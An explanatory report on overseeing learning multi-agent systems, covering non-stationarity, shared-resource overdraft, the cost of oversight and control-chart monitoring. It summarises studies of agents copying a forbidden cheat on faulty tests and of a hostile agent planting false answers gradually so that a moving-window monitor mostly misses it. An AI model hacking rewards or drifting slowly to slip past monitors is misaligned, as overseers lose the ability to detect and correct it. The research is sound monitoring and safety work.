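# Oversight and accountability in multi-agent systems that learn

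## What a learning multi-agent system is and what overseeing one involves

A learning multi-agent system is a group of agents, usually computer programs, that act in a shared environment, where at least some of them change their behaviour with experience. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) lists scheduling electricity, timing traffic signals and trading securities among the current uses of multi-agent systems. Language models have added to these uses. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites coding tools that now ship with teams of agents, and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which many agents produced together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found that companies rarely connect their agents on purpose. The agents can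 still interact through the documents, calendars and code that they all edit.

Overseeing such a system means monitoring it and having the power to intervene. The overseer may be a person, an organisation or another program. Because the agents learn, they can improve at their tasks and cope with conditions nobody planned for, but their joint behaviour next month may also differ from what anyone examined today.

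### Agents and their shared environment

An agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy fits on one line, but a language-model agent's policy depends on billions of numbers inside the model (its weights), its written instructions, and any other text in its input. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts this kind of agent, which works out what to do as it runs, with conventional programs, which follow steps written beforehand.

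A reward is a number that scores how well an action turned out. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Deployed language-model agents often receive no reward, only an instruction and the results of their actions.

The environment is everything an agent acts on, and agents share it when one agent's actions change what the others find there. The usual mathematical model is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In the version in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), $N$ agents face a common state $s$ and each picks an action $a_i$, usually at the same time. The joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which no single agent controls, then determines the probability of the next state, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and each agent's reward, $R_i(s,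 a, s')$.

### Three ways agents change

The oldest way for an agent to learn is to update its weights. Training adjusts them slightly after each batch of experience. The changes persist, and every copy of the updated model includes them. Updating weights requires a training process, which an operator can date and record, and can reverse by restoring a saved copy of the old weights.

An agent with fixed weights still adapts when its context changes. The context is the text the model reads before it acts, including instructions, notes from earlier tasks, and messages from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how strong this effect can be. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by a forbidden cheat, and each could open a file of its teammates' submissions. Four percent of agents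 cheated when the file held only honest work, and 94 percent did when it held a cheat labeled "accepted". The change lasted as long as the conversation did. The agents then got a new problem and an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent.

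A group of agents can also reorganise itself. The system in *MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes its team structure during a task. One language model plans how many agents to use, their roles, how they are linked and what they can see of one another's work. Another model reads the record of the collaboration and flags problems in how the agents worked together, such as a missing check, but not whether their answer was right. The planner may then make up to three changes. In one run, the system expanded an overloaded worker into a small team. The system also records lessons about which structures suit which tasks in a playbook for later runs. With the models' weights fixed throughout, it averaged 74.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for the best alternative.

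Other papers use finer categories. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), for example, gives the tools that agents write for themselves their own category. Under any of these schemes, an operator who freezes the weights blocks only one of the ways the group's behaviour can change.

### Why one agent's learning changes the problem for the rest

Take a single agent $i$ in the stochastic game. The odds it faces of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after its own action $a_i$ are

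$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$. (The product assumes that the others choose independently, given the state.) The rules of the world, $T$, may never change. The other agents' policies sit inside the sum, though, so $T_i$ can change whenever one of them learns. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats it as what sets multi-agent learning apart from the single-agent kind.

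Maisonhaute and colleagues use the simplest case, rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best reply is always paper. Once the opponent learns to play something else, paper may be a mistake, even though the rules have not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that when other agents are learning, an agent's expected reward can change even if its own policy stays fixed, and the standard guarantees that a lone learner will settle on a good policy no longer hold.

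A monitor compares new behaviour with a baseline, a record of what was normal before. A group that learns is meant to change gradually (drift), so a departure from the baseline may be useful learning or the start of some harm. An overseer who treats every departure as harm will raise many false alarms.

### A shared resource of 100 units

Suppose ten agents share a resource, such as water, electricity or computing time, that can supply 100 units an hour. Each agent starts by asking for 8 units, so the group takes 80. Occasionally an agent tries asking for one more unit. It receives the extra unit with no bad result, so its learning rule keeps the larger request. Once every agent has done this twice, the group takes all 100 units.

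Suppose each unit taken beyond 100 reduces later supply by 2 units, and all ten agents share that loss equally. An agent that goes from 10 units to 11 gains 1 unit and loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. The other nine lose 0.2 each, so the group is 1 unit worse off. But each of the nine has the same incentive to take more. If all ten ask for 11, the group takes 110, later supply falls by 20 units, and each agent ends up with 11 − 2 = 9 units instead of 10. No agent can fix this alone, because one that went back to 10 would give up 1 unit and recover only 0.2.

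Here, a norm is a stated rule about acceptable behaviour, such as a cap of 10 units per agent. An emergent norm is a lasting pattern of group behaviour that no designer wrote into any agent, such as steadily overdrawing the resource. Alqithami formally defines the harmful case as one where the chance that the group breaks a stated norm stays above some threshold $\varepsilon$, even though no individual policy encodes the violation. This definition fits the overdraft well, since 110 is the group's total. It fits Alqithami's own test game less well, because a scheduler there keeps the total within capacity and the violation is a single agent's large allocation.

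The numbers above are invented, but the pattern has appeared in experiments. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put simulated agents in a world where apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and don't regrow at all in a patch that the agents have stripped. An agent that trained alone learned to harvest sustainably. Agents that trained together did well for about 900 episodes, then became so quick at harvesting that they wiped out the stock each time. At the low point they collected less than half of what they had collected at the start, when they moved at random. Their harvests improved again with further training because they learned to knock rivals out of play for 25 steps, which left fewer harvesters at any moment and let the apples recover.

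Current language models show something similar with no training in the task. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of one model a common energy reserve and told each copy only to keep its own supply going. The copies could not communicate. Groups of GPT, Gemini and Grok models kept the reserve healthy as long as its fastest rate of renewal covered demand. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, average reserves fell below their most productive level within five to seven rounds. This failure differs somewhat from the one in the arithmetic because, by the paper's calculations, even purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The models therefore behaved as if they were short-sighted.

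A shared resource can also go to waste. Paliskara and colleagues had agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64 percent. Inaction was part of the problem. In teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent with four agents to 10 percent with sixteen.

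Some emergent norms are harmless or helpful, so an overseer who suppressed every pattern that nobody designed would lose good ones too. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a naming game in which populations of language models settled on shared conventions without central coordination, but also developed collective biases that the individual models lacked. It also describes a game of repeated giving, in which cooperation rose over ten generations among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o, both now old models.

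### Seeing, causing and answering

Several words that people use loosely in this area mean different things, and the ten agents help to separate them.

- Monitoring is collecting and examining information about what the agents do, for instance by adding up their requests every hour.
- Intervention is acting on the system to change its course: refusing requests above 10 units, switching an agent off, or changing its reward.
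- Transparency is the degree to which people can see and understand what the system did and why. A readable log of every request would provide a good deal of it.
- Causal responsibility is the degree to which an agent's actions brought about an outcome.
- Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The managers who deployed the agents might have to explain the overdraft to a board that can cut their allocations.
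- Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A contract could place it on the owner of the resource, whichever agent took too much.

Now suppose that the log is perfect. It records every request, with the time and the agent's identity, and shows that agent 7 was the first to ask for 11 units. Agent 7 runs under an account that three departments share, and no record links the request to any of them. Reid and colleagues call this a principal attribution failure, where the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. They trace it to shared credentials, to agents that serve several people without recording whose task is whose, and to identity systems that do not tie agents to owners. In all these cases, investigators know which agent was at fault but cannot find anyone to answer for it. Reid and colleagues also observe that the agent cannot answer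 for itself, because nobody can sanction an AI or hold it accountable.

Better identity records would help identify a person, but would not oblige that person to explain anything or give anyone the standing to ask for an explanation. Alqithami's engineering framework illustrates this gap. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of events, estimates each agent's share of responsibility for a given event, and penalises the agents with the highest scores. In this report's terms, these functions are monitoring, estimating causal responsibility, and intervention. Calling people to account is left to the outside auditors who may read the ledger.

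Causal responsibility can be unclear even when the facts are complete. If all ten agents draw 11 units, removing any one agent's extra unit leaves the group drawing 109, which is still an overdraft. A test of whether the overdraft would have happened without that unit therefore clears every agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations assign accountability to particular roles in advance, so that someone has to answer for the outcome even if no agent is ever found to have been decisive.

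### Why a check before release is not enough

A developer could test each of the ten agents alone before release, with the whole resource available to it. Every agent would ask for 8 units and pass. The test would be accurate but would miss the overdraft, which happens only when the other nine agents are also using the resource.

In Vaid's experiments, the model that cheated in 94 percent of cases after seeing an accepted cheat had cheated in only 7 percent when it worked alone. Part of the difference came from a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Testing models one at a time still has some value, because some models keep behaving well after seeing a teammate cheat, at least on this task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty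 test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Reid and colleagues advise testing the whole group over many rounds, in conditions close to real use. This is better but still has limits. Ten agents with ten possible requests each can produce ten billion joint actions in a single round, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes on different runs. The result also depends on when the test is run. In the apple experiment, the group would have passed a test that stopped before episode 900, shortly before it ruined its resource, and failed one at episode 1,500, shortly before it recovered. After release, the agents keep learning and operators add some and remove others, so even thorough test results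 may soon be out of date.

Oversight therefore has to continue for as long as the agents learn. Agents that are allowed to keep learning can outperform the same agents with their behaviour frozen, a gain called the adaptive benefit, but monitoring and correction may reduce that gain. Oversight also raises the question of who can be held to account when harm results from the sum of everyone's small contributions. One person can watch ten agents, but it is uncertain whether anyone can oversee a network of thousands.

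## What learning adds and how to measure what oversight costs

An evaluator can measure the cost of oversight by running the same system three times, on the same tasks and under the same conditions. In the free run, the agents keep learning and nobody intervenes. In the frozen run, their weights, memory and roles stay as they were at the start. In the overseen run, the agents learn while an overseer monitors them and sometimes corrects them. If $J$ is the average task performance in a run, before any deduction for harm, then

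$$\text{adaptive benefit} = J(\text{free}) - J(\text{frozen})$$

$$\text{cost of oversight} = J(\text{free}) - J(\text{overseen})$$

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{J(\text{overseen}) - J(\text{frozen})}{J(\text{free}) - J(\text{frozen})}$$

Suppose the frozen system scores 60, the free one 100 and the overseen one 92. Learning adds 40 points and oversight removes 8 of them, so the overseen system keeps 32/40, or 80 percent, of the adaptive benefit.

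Now suppose that the free system does 15 points of harm and the overseen system does 3. After subtracting harm, the free system scores 85 and the overseen one 89, so oversight is worth having. Oversight would break even if it lowered performance by 12 points, which would leave the system with 70 percent of the benefit. The comparison requires a judgement about how to put harm and performance on one scale, which some people will refuse to make for serious harms.

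The share retained also becomes unstable when learning adds little. If the free system scored only 62, the same 8-point loss would put the overseen system at 54, below the frozen system's 60, and the share would be −300 percent. Researchers who study memory usually compare free with frozen, and researchers who study safety constraints usually compare free with constrained, so few experiments provide all three scores. Running the free system outside a simulation also means allowing the harm that oversight is meant to prevent.

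### Delay, wrongful interventions and lost exploration

Checking takes time and computing power, whether or not the overseer finds anything. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost of a case when some decisions go to a person:

$$C = c_A\,\mathbb{E}[T] + (c_H - c_A)\sum_s D(s)\,G(s)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the expected number of decisions in the case, $c_A$ is the cost of a decision the agent makes alone, and $c_H$ is the cost of one that goes to a person. $D(s)$ is how often situation $s$ is likely to come up, and $G(s)$ is 1 if the rules send that situation to a person and 0 otherwise. With ten decisions at $0.10 each, an unsupervised case costs $1. Sending two of the ten to a person at $3 each raises the cost to $6.80. A second version of the formula adds a penalty for mistakes in unreviewed decisions, so loosening the rules reduces the cost of review but increases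 the cost of errors.

Heavy checks on every action might make a multi-agent system too slow to use. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) argues that checks should cover only actions that could break a safety-critical rule, such as deleting files or sending data outside the organisation.

Overseers also stop things that they should have allowed. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that can ask a human before it acts, when each knows something that the other does not. Suppose the AI's information marks a fraction $q$ of its proposals as doubtful, and the AI starts asking about all of them instead of only the doubtful ones. The human cannot see which proposals are sound and blocks some of those too. The value of oversight then falls by

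$$(1-q)\,[\,b\,(f + c_{\text{ov}}) + c_{\text{ask}}\,]$$

where $b$ is the chance that the human's own information leads to a block, $f$ is the value of a sound proposal, $c_{\text{ov}}$ is the cost of the human's intervention and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of asking. If a fifth of proposals are doubtful, $b$ is one half, $f$ is 10, $c_{\text{ov}}$ is 1 and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is 0.5, the loss is 4.8 per proposal. Blocked good work accounts for 4 of that, so with these numbers the wrongful interventions cost far more than the procedure.

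Lost exploration is harder to see, because it consists of improvements that the agents never found. Researchers have studied it in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it does not know. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), the learner must keep its total reward close to what a familiar default option would have earned. Suppose the default pays 10 a round and the learner must always have at least 90 percent of the default's total. Because an untried option might pay nothing, the learner has to take the default for nine rounds, earning 90, before it can try an option that it could have tried in round one without the rule.

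Stricter rules delay learning further, and some are impossible to satisfy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no learner can guarantee that the rewards it actually receives never fall behind the default's, because rewards are partly luck and even an exact copy of the default could fall behind. Checking less often reduces the delay. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a manager who reviews the total every few days, and proves a bound on the learner's losses in which the rule's effect shrinks as reviews become rarer. However, rarer reviews also mean that a shortfall can go unnoticed for longer.

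### How much coordination and experience add

A team's gain from coordination needs to be measured separately from its gain from learning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from coordination across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. On average, the teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task.

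On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8 percent. One agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied operations. On PlanCraft, a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Teams tended to add little once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

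Some of these teams had a coordinator that reviewed the members' work. On PlanCraft, coordinated teams scored 0.282, compared with 0.170 for teams that pooled their answers unchecked. On command-line tasks, coordinated teams scored 19 percent below the single agent, while unchecked teams scored about 2 percent above it. The command-line and software results come from only 20 tasks per combination. The teams had at most four agents, and the models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

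Larger teams use more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) even when they help. In the software-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the average number of tokens used per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose with each agent added beyond that.

The nearest measurements of what learning adds come from comparing teams that carry a memory from task to task with teams that start each task afresh. Teams that start afresh are close to a frozen system, although an operator could also freeze a memory that the agents have already filled. In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory*, Hao, Long and Zhao (2026) gave each agent a private store of past solutions and a way to generate new approaches when the old ones did not fit. A separate model judged each stage of the work, and its judgments shifted the agent towards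 old solutions or new ones. Across three team frameworks and five small open models, this memory raised average accuracy by 26.1 percent. The largest gain in points was from 45.7 to 67.8 out of 100, an adaptive benefit of 22.1 points for that team.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, found much smaller gains. They ran teams through 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work, using four models. Their memory system improved the running average in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and task type, by between 0.3 and 5.9 points, and lowered it in one. The changes average 1.5 points. The gap may be partly because Hao and colleagues used many problems with a definite right answer, while Wu and colleagues had a language model grade the results, including how well the agents communicated.

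Experience can make a team worse. Hao and colleagues tested teams on competition mathematics, and one team solved 14 of 60 problems with no memory but only 8 with a memory that all its members shared. They argue that agents that draw on the same memory grow alike, so the team loses the variety that justified having several agents. Wu and colleagues also found that private memories worked better than shared ones on coding, but by less than a point. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), Llama-based agents that kept both records of past attempts and general lessons did worse in later rounds, particularly on simulated science tasks.

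Wu and colleagues also varied team size on 16 research tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven agents scored slightly lower than five (62.2 against 62.6) and used 23 percent more tokens. With one of the Qwen models, seven agents did far better than one (55.1 against 35.6), but three did slightly worse than one.

An overseer who lowers a team's performance by 1 point would cancel about 5 percent of the largest benefit that Hao and colleagues measured, but two thirds of the average benefit in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. In the second case, freezing the memory might be better than overseeing it.

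### Performance under a safety constraint

Multi-agent reinforcement learning provides the clearest measurements of how much a constraint reduces performance, because researchers can train the same agents with and without it. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) uses a standard set of tasks in which several agents move a simulated robot, each controlling some of its joints. The agents earn reward for moving fast and incur a safety cost whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit, with a budget of 25 per episode. The table compares MAPPO, an unconstrained learner, with MAPPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a multiple of the safety cost from the reward and raises the multiple when the agents exceed the budget.

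| Robot and number of agents | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, constrained | Change | Safety cost, unconstrained | Safety cost, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 4 | 1,486 | 1,253 | −16% | 342 | 1.5 |
| Ant, 2 | 1,386 | 1,038 | −25% | 286 | 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 3,068 | 1,882 | −39% | 667 | 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 | 3,381 | 1,754 | −48% | 806 | 2.2 |

The constrained agents earned between a sixth and a half less reward but almost eliminated violations. Some of that loss was avoidable, since they used less than a tenth of their safety budget. Patel and Truong's method, which lets agents post warnings on a shared board when they predict trouble, used about half of the budget and earned 9 percent more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian on average. It also learned faster, with an average reward of 1,221 over the first million steps, compared with 881. The agents explored more by breaking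 the safety limit more often while they were learning. Between 29 and 45 percent of test episodes went over budget, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

However, the constraint does not always cause the difference between two training methods. On a navigation task where no method incurred any safety cost, MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 6.1 and MAPPO scored 2.4. The constraint cannot explain that gap because no method came near the limit, so other training settings probably do. On two harder navigation tasks, no method stayed within the limit.

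The weight given to harm in training can be too low as well as too high. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained eight agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft, with a safety cost based mainly on the units they lost. Agents that ignored the cost won 63 percent of battles. When the cost had the same weight as the reward, they won 97 percent and their average cost fell from 5.28 to 1.75. They may have won more because units that stay alive can keep fighting. When the cost had five times the weight of the reward, the agents learned to avoid combat and won no battles. On the two-agent HalfCheetah task, where speed earns reward but also breaks the safety limit, extra caution reduced reward. Agents trained with a fixed weight that kept them far below the limit earned 10 to 25 percent less reward than agents trained with a weight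 that adjusted to their behaviour. Each comparison rests on about three runs per setting.

Constraints in such experiments are also less burdensome than real oversight. The simulator reports every violation correctly, so there are no false alarms, and there is no wait for a reviewer. For systems of language-model agents, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a "multi-agent security tax", in which stronger monitoring and controls reduce harmful behaviour but make the agents collaborate less efficiently and perform worse.

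### Must oversight cost adaptivity?

There is a general argument that it must. Agents learn because nobody knows the right behaviour in advance. A constraint written beforehand will therefore sometimes forbid the behaviour that turns out to be best. The overseer cannot tell when this has happened, so the constraint stays in place and the system performs worse than it could have. The argument has a mathematical core. If $S$ is the set of policies that the constraint allows, then

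$$\max_{\pi \in S} J(\pi) \le \max_{\pi} J(\pi)$$

because removing options can never improve the best one.

People often know some of what is wrong without knowing what is best, so the claim that nobody knows the right behaviour is only partly true. In the example of ten agents sharing 100 units, no one may know the ideal allocation, but everyone knows that the supply is 100. A rule against behaviour that no good policy would include removes nothing of value. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* notes that some requirements translate well into budgets or permissions, while an instruction such as "be careful with this data" may have to stay with human reviewers. The claim that nobody knows the right behaviour is strongest for vaguer requirements like this one.

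Even precise rules may need someone to enforce them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that, among joint policies of an AI and a human that never lead to an unsafe action, the one with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither side can reduce oversight by changing only its own behaviour while staying safe. The theorem does not show that safety is possible with no oversight.

The claim that constraints forbid the best behaviour has a different problem. The inequality compares the best policies that exist, but $J(\text{free})$ measures what the agents actually reach, which may be much worse. In the shared-resource example, ten agents that are free to take 11 units each end up with 9 each, or 90 in total, while a cap of 10 gives them 100 in total. The cost of oversight is therefore −10, before the expense of enforcing the cap. In Alqithami's simulations, a fixed clamp on allocations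 also beat agents that learned.

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) gives an even simpler case. Two agents start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each earns 1 for reaching the other's starting corner. If they meet on a square, they get stuck and earn nothing. Each can go clockwise or counterclockwise, so if both choose at random, they collide half the time. A rule that allows only clockwise moves removes half of their options, but it guarantees that both arrive because each agent can now predict the other.

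Predictability seems to help learning agents in less artificial settings as well. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained agents in a game between pedestrians and vehicles. Agents given extra rewards for following social norms, including being predictable, did about as well as language models instructed in the same norms, but agents trained on the task reward alone did not. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (2025) studies negotiations over air traffic in which a regulator's influence grows with each round. More rounds can make the whole system more efficient, but the parties take longer to agree and have less freedom in what they propose. A constraint can therefore improve performance in one way and reduce it in another, so its net effect has to be measured.

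The last premise concerns what the overseer knows. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. If the human always judges correctly and waiting does no harm, oversight has no downside, since good actions go ahead and bad ones are stopped. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Even a perfectly rational human can then stop a good action if only the AI has seen the facts in its favour.

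Real reviewers have more trouble than that. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled the risk of 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they often disagreed about which actions were dangerous. Reviewers also tire, and the paper found that safety was highest when the system sent them only some of the agents' actions, and fell when it sent more. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) concludes that reviewers should spend their effort where it improves results most, because rechecking a reliable component takes time away from checking a fragile one.

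The argument therefore shows that oversight can reduce adaptivity, and the robot experiments confirm that it sometimes does, but the argument does not show that this always has to happen. The loss is most likely when the agents discover something useful that an older rule forbids and the overseer cannot recognise its value. If the overseer could reliably tell useful changes from harmful ones, little would be lost except time.

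## Monitoring a system that is meant to change

The control chart is the most common tool for detecting changes in a process. Walter Shewhart invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s to separate real changes in manufacturing from the variation that is always there. An operator can use the same chart to monitor a group of learning agents, but its standard form assumes that a healthy process stays the same.

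### How a control chart works

A control chart tracks one number over time. The operator chooses a reference window, a set of past readings from a period when nothing seemed wrong, and calculates their mean $\hat\mu$ and their standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, which measures how widely they spread. A new reading raises an alarm if it falls outside

$$\hat\mu \pm k\,\hat\sigma$$

where a larger $k$ makes the chart more tolerant. Suppose that the ten agents from the earlier example request 80 units an hour in total, with a standard deviation of 2. With $k = 3$ the limits are 74 and 86, so a total of 85 raises no alarm and a total of 90 does.

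If the readings follow a normal distribution, this chart gives a false alarm on about one in 370 of them (0.27 percent). *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the customary risk level arbitrary and leaves the choice to managers. The risk changes when the data are lopsided. In NIST's example of a count of rare events, the probability of crossing the upper limit by chance rises from 0.1 percent to 0.9 percent.

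The limits are also estimates. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an operator who follows the standard procedure will underestimate the standard deviation about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow and false alarms more frequent. An operator who responds to a false alarm by adjusting a healthy process makes its output more variable.

A reference window can be fixed or moving. A fixed window might cover the first 200 readings, after which the limits never change. A moving window always covers the latest 200, so the limits follow recent behaviour.

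### A slow drift under each kind of baseline

Suppose the agents' total request starts to rise by 0.01 standard deviations, or 0.02 units, an hour. On the fixed chart, the average reading reaches the upper limit after 300 hours, but random variation will usually push a single reading over the limit at around hour 100. By hour 600, nearly every reading raises an alarm.

On the moving chart, the mean of the last 200 readings describes the group as it was about 100 hours ago, so it lags the current level by about 1 standard deviation. The drift also spreads out the readings in the window, which widens the limits by about 15 percent. Roughly 0.7 percent of readings cross the limits, compared with 0.27 percent when there is no drift, and an operator could easily miss the difference. After 1,000 hours the group requests all 100 units the resource can supply, but the average reading is still only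 1 standard deviation above the window's mean, as it was at hour 300.

The fixed chart raises alarms and the moving chart mostly does not, whatever the reason for the rise. The agents may be serving more customers, or they may be about to overdraw the resource.

### Adding up small deviations

An ordinary control chart judges each reading alone, so a long run of slightly high readings may never raise an alarm. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. The operator first expresses each reading as a number of standard deviations above the baseline, $z_n$. From this the operator subtracts an allowance $c$, usually half the size of the shift that matters, and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero:

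$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n - c)$$

An alarm sounds when $C_n$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance pulls the total back towards zero while the process is healthy, and only a sustained rise can overcome that pull. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with a baseline mean of 50, a standard deviation of 5, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The true mean rises to about 56.5 at the eighth reading.

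| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

An ordinary chart with $k = 3$ would have an upper limit of 65, and none of these readings comes near it. The CUSUM raises an alarm at reading 12, the fifth after the change. On average, a CUSUM with these settings detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 readings, compared with 44 for the ordinary chart. It also gives fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, averaging 2.0 readings to the CUSUM's 2.6.

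*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews proofs by Gary Lorden and George Moustakides that, for a given rate of false alarms, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. The proofs apply to a version of CUSUM that replaces $z_n - c$ with $\log\,[f_1(x_n)/f_0(x_n)]$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of readings before and after the change. The operator has to know both distributions, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out is impractical for the text that language models read and write.

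A more sensitive chart still doesn't show whether a change is good. If the ten agents' requests drift as before, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline and the settings above passes its threshold at around hour 80, ignoring random variation. It would detect a coming overdraft sooner than the ordinary chart, but it would also raise false alarms about useful learning sooner.

### Five agents and fifty questions

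Requests for a resource are already numbers, but language-model agents produce text. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found a way to chart a whole group of them. They put the same $M$ questions to every agent at each time step. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The difference between agent $n$ at time $t$ and agent $n'$ at time $t'$ is then

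$$D = \frac{1}{M}\,\lVert \bar X_n^{(t)} - \bar X_{n'}^{(t')} \rVert$$

where $\bar X_n^{(t)}$ is the table of that agent's embedded answers, averaged over repeated tries, and the bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences.

Helm and colleagues use these differences to draw a map with one point for each agent at each time, placing agents with similar answers close together. They then compare the set of points at each time with the sets at all other times, and arrange the times along a line. The chart plots the group's position on that line, which shows how much the group's answers have changed, but not whether they have become more accurate.

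The main simulation used 50 questions and five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Forty questions had permanent answers. The other ten represented things like the weather or a share price, and each answer had a 4 percent chance of changing at every step. Each agent started with ten answers that no other agent had, eight permanent and two changing. It received updates to its two changing answers and could learn everything else only by asking the other agents.

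In one version, the agents never replaced an answer they already had. Their accuracy on the ten changing questions fell to about 20 percent, which is what an agent would score if it knew the answers to only its own two questions. In the other version, the agents stored new answers and favoured recent ones, and did much better on the changing questions. Both versions got nearly all the permanent questions right. Freezing memory would therefore have made this group easy to monitor but much less useful.

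Helm and colleagues then charted the group that kept learning. With a fixed baseline, taken from steps 100 to 300, the reading drifted below the lower limit and repeatedly raised false alarms. With a moving window of 200 steps, it stayed mostly within the limits.

Next, they made one of the five agents hostile, which then gave a planted false answer. The moving chart raised several alarms in a row when the agent switched abruptly, but when it switched gradually, the chart's limits moved with the change and most readings stayed inside them. The honest agents' accuracy fell sharply after the abrupt switch but partly recovered. After the gradual one, it declined slowly and settled at a lower level.

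Repeating this hundreds of times with a language model would have been expensive, so Helm and colleagues wrote a simple program to stand in for it. The program returns a stored answer if it has one and "I don't know" if it doesn't, and it repeats false answers at about the same rate as the language model. Its accuracy over time was almost identical to the model's. Across 100 runs of each kind, gradual harm raised fewer alarms than abrupt harm at every setting of $k$ they tried.

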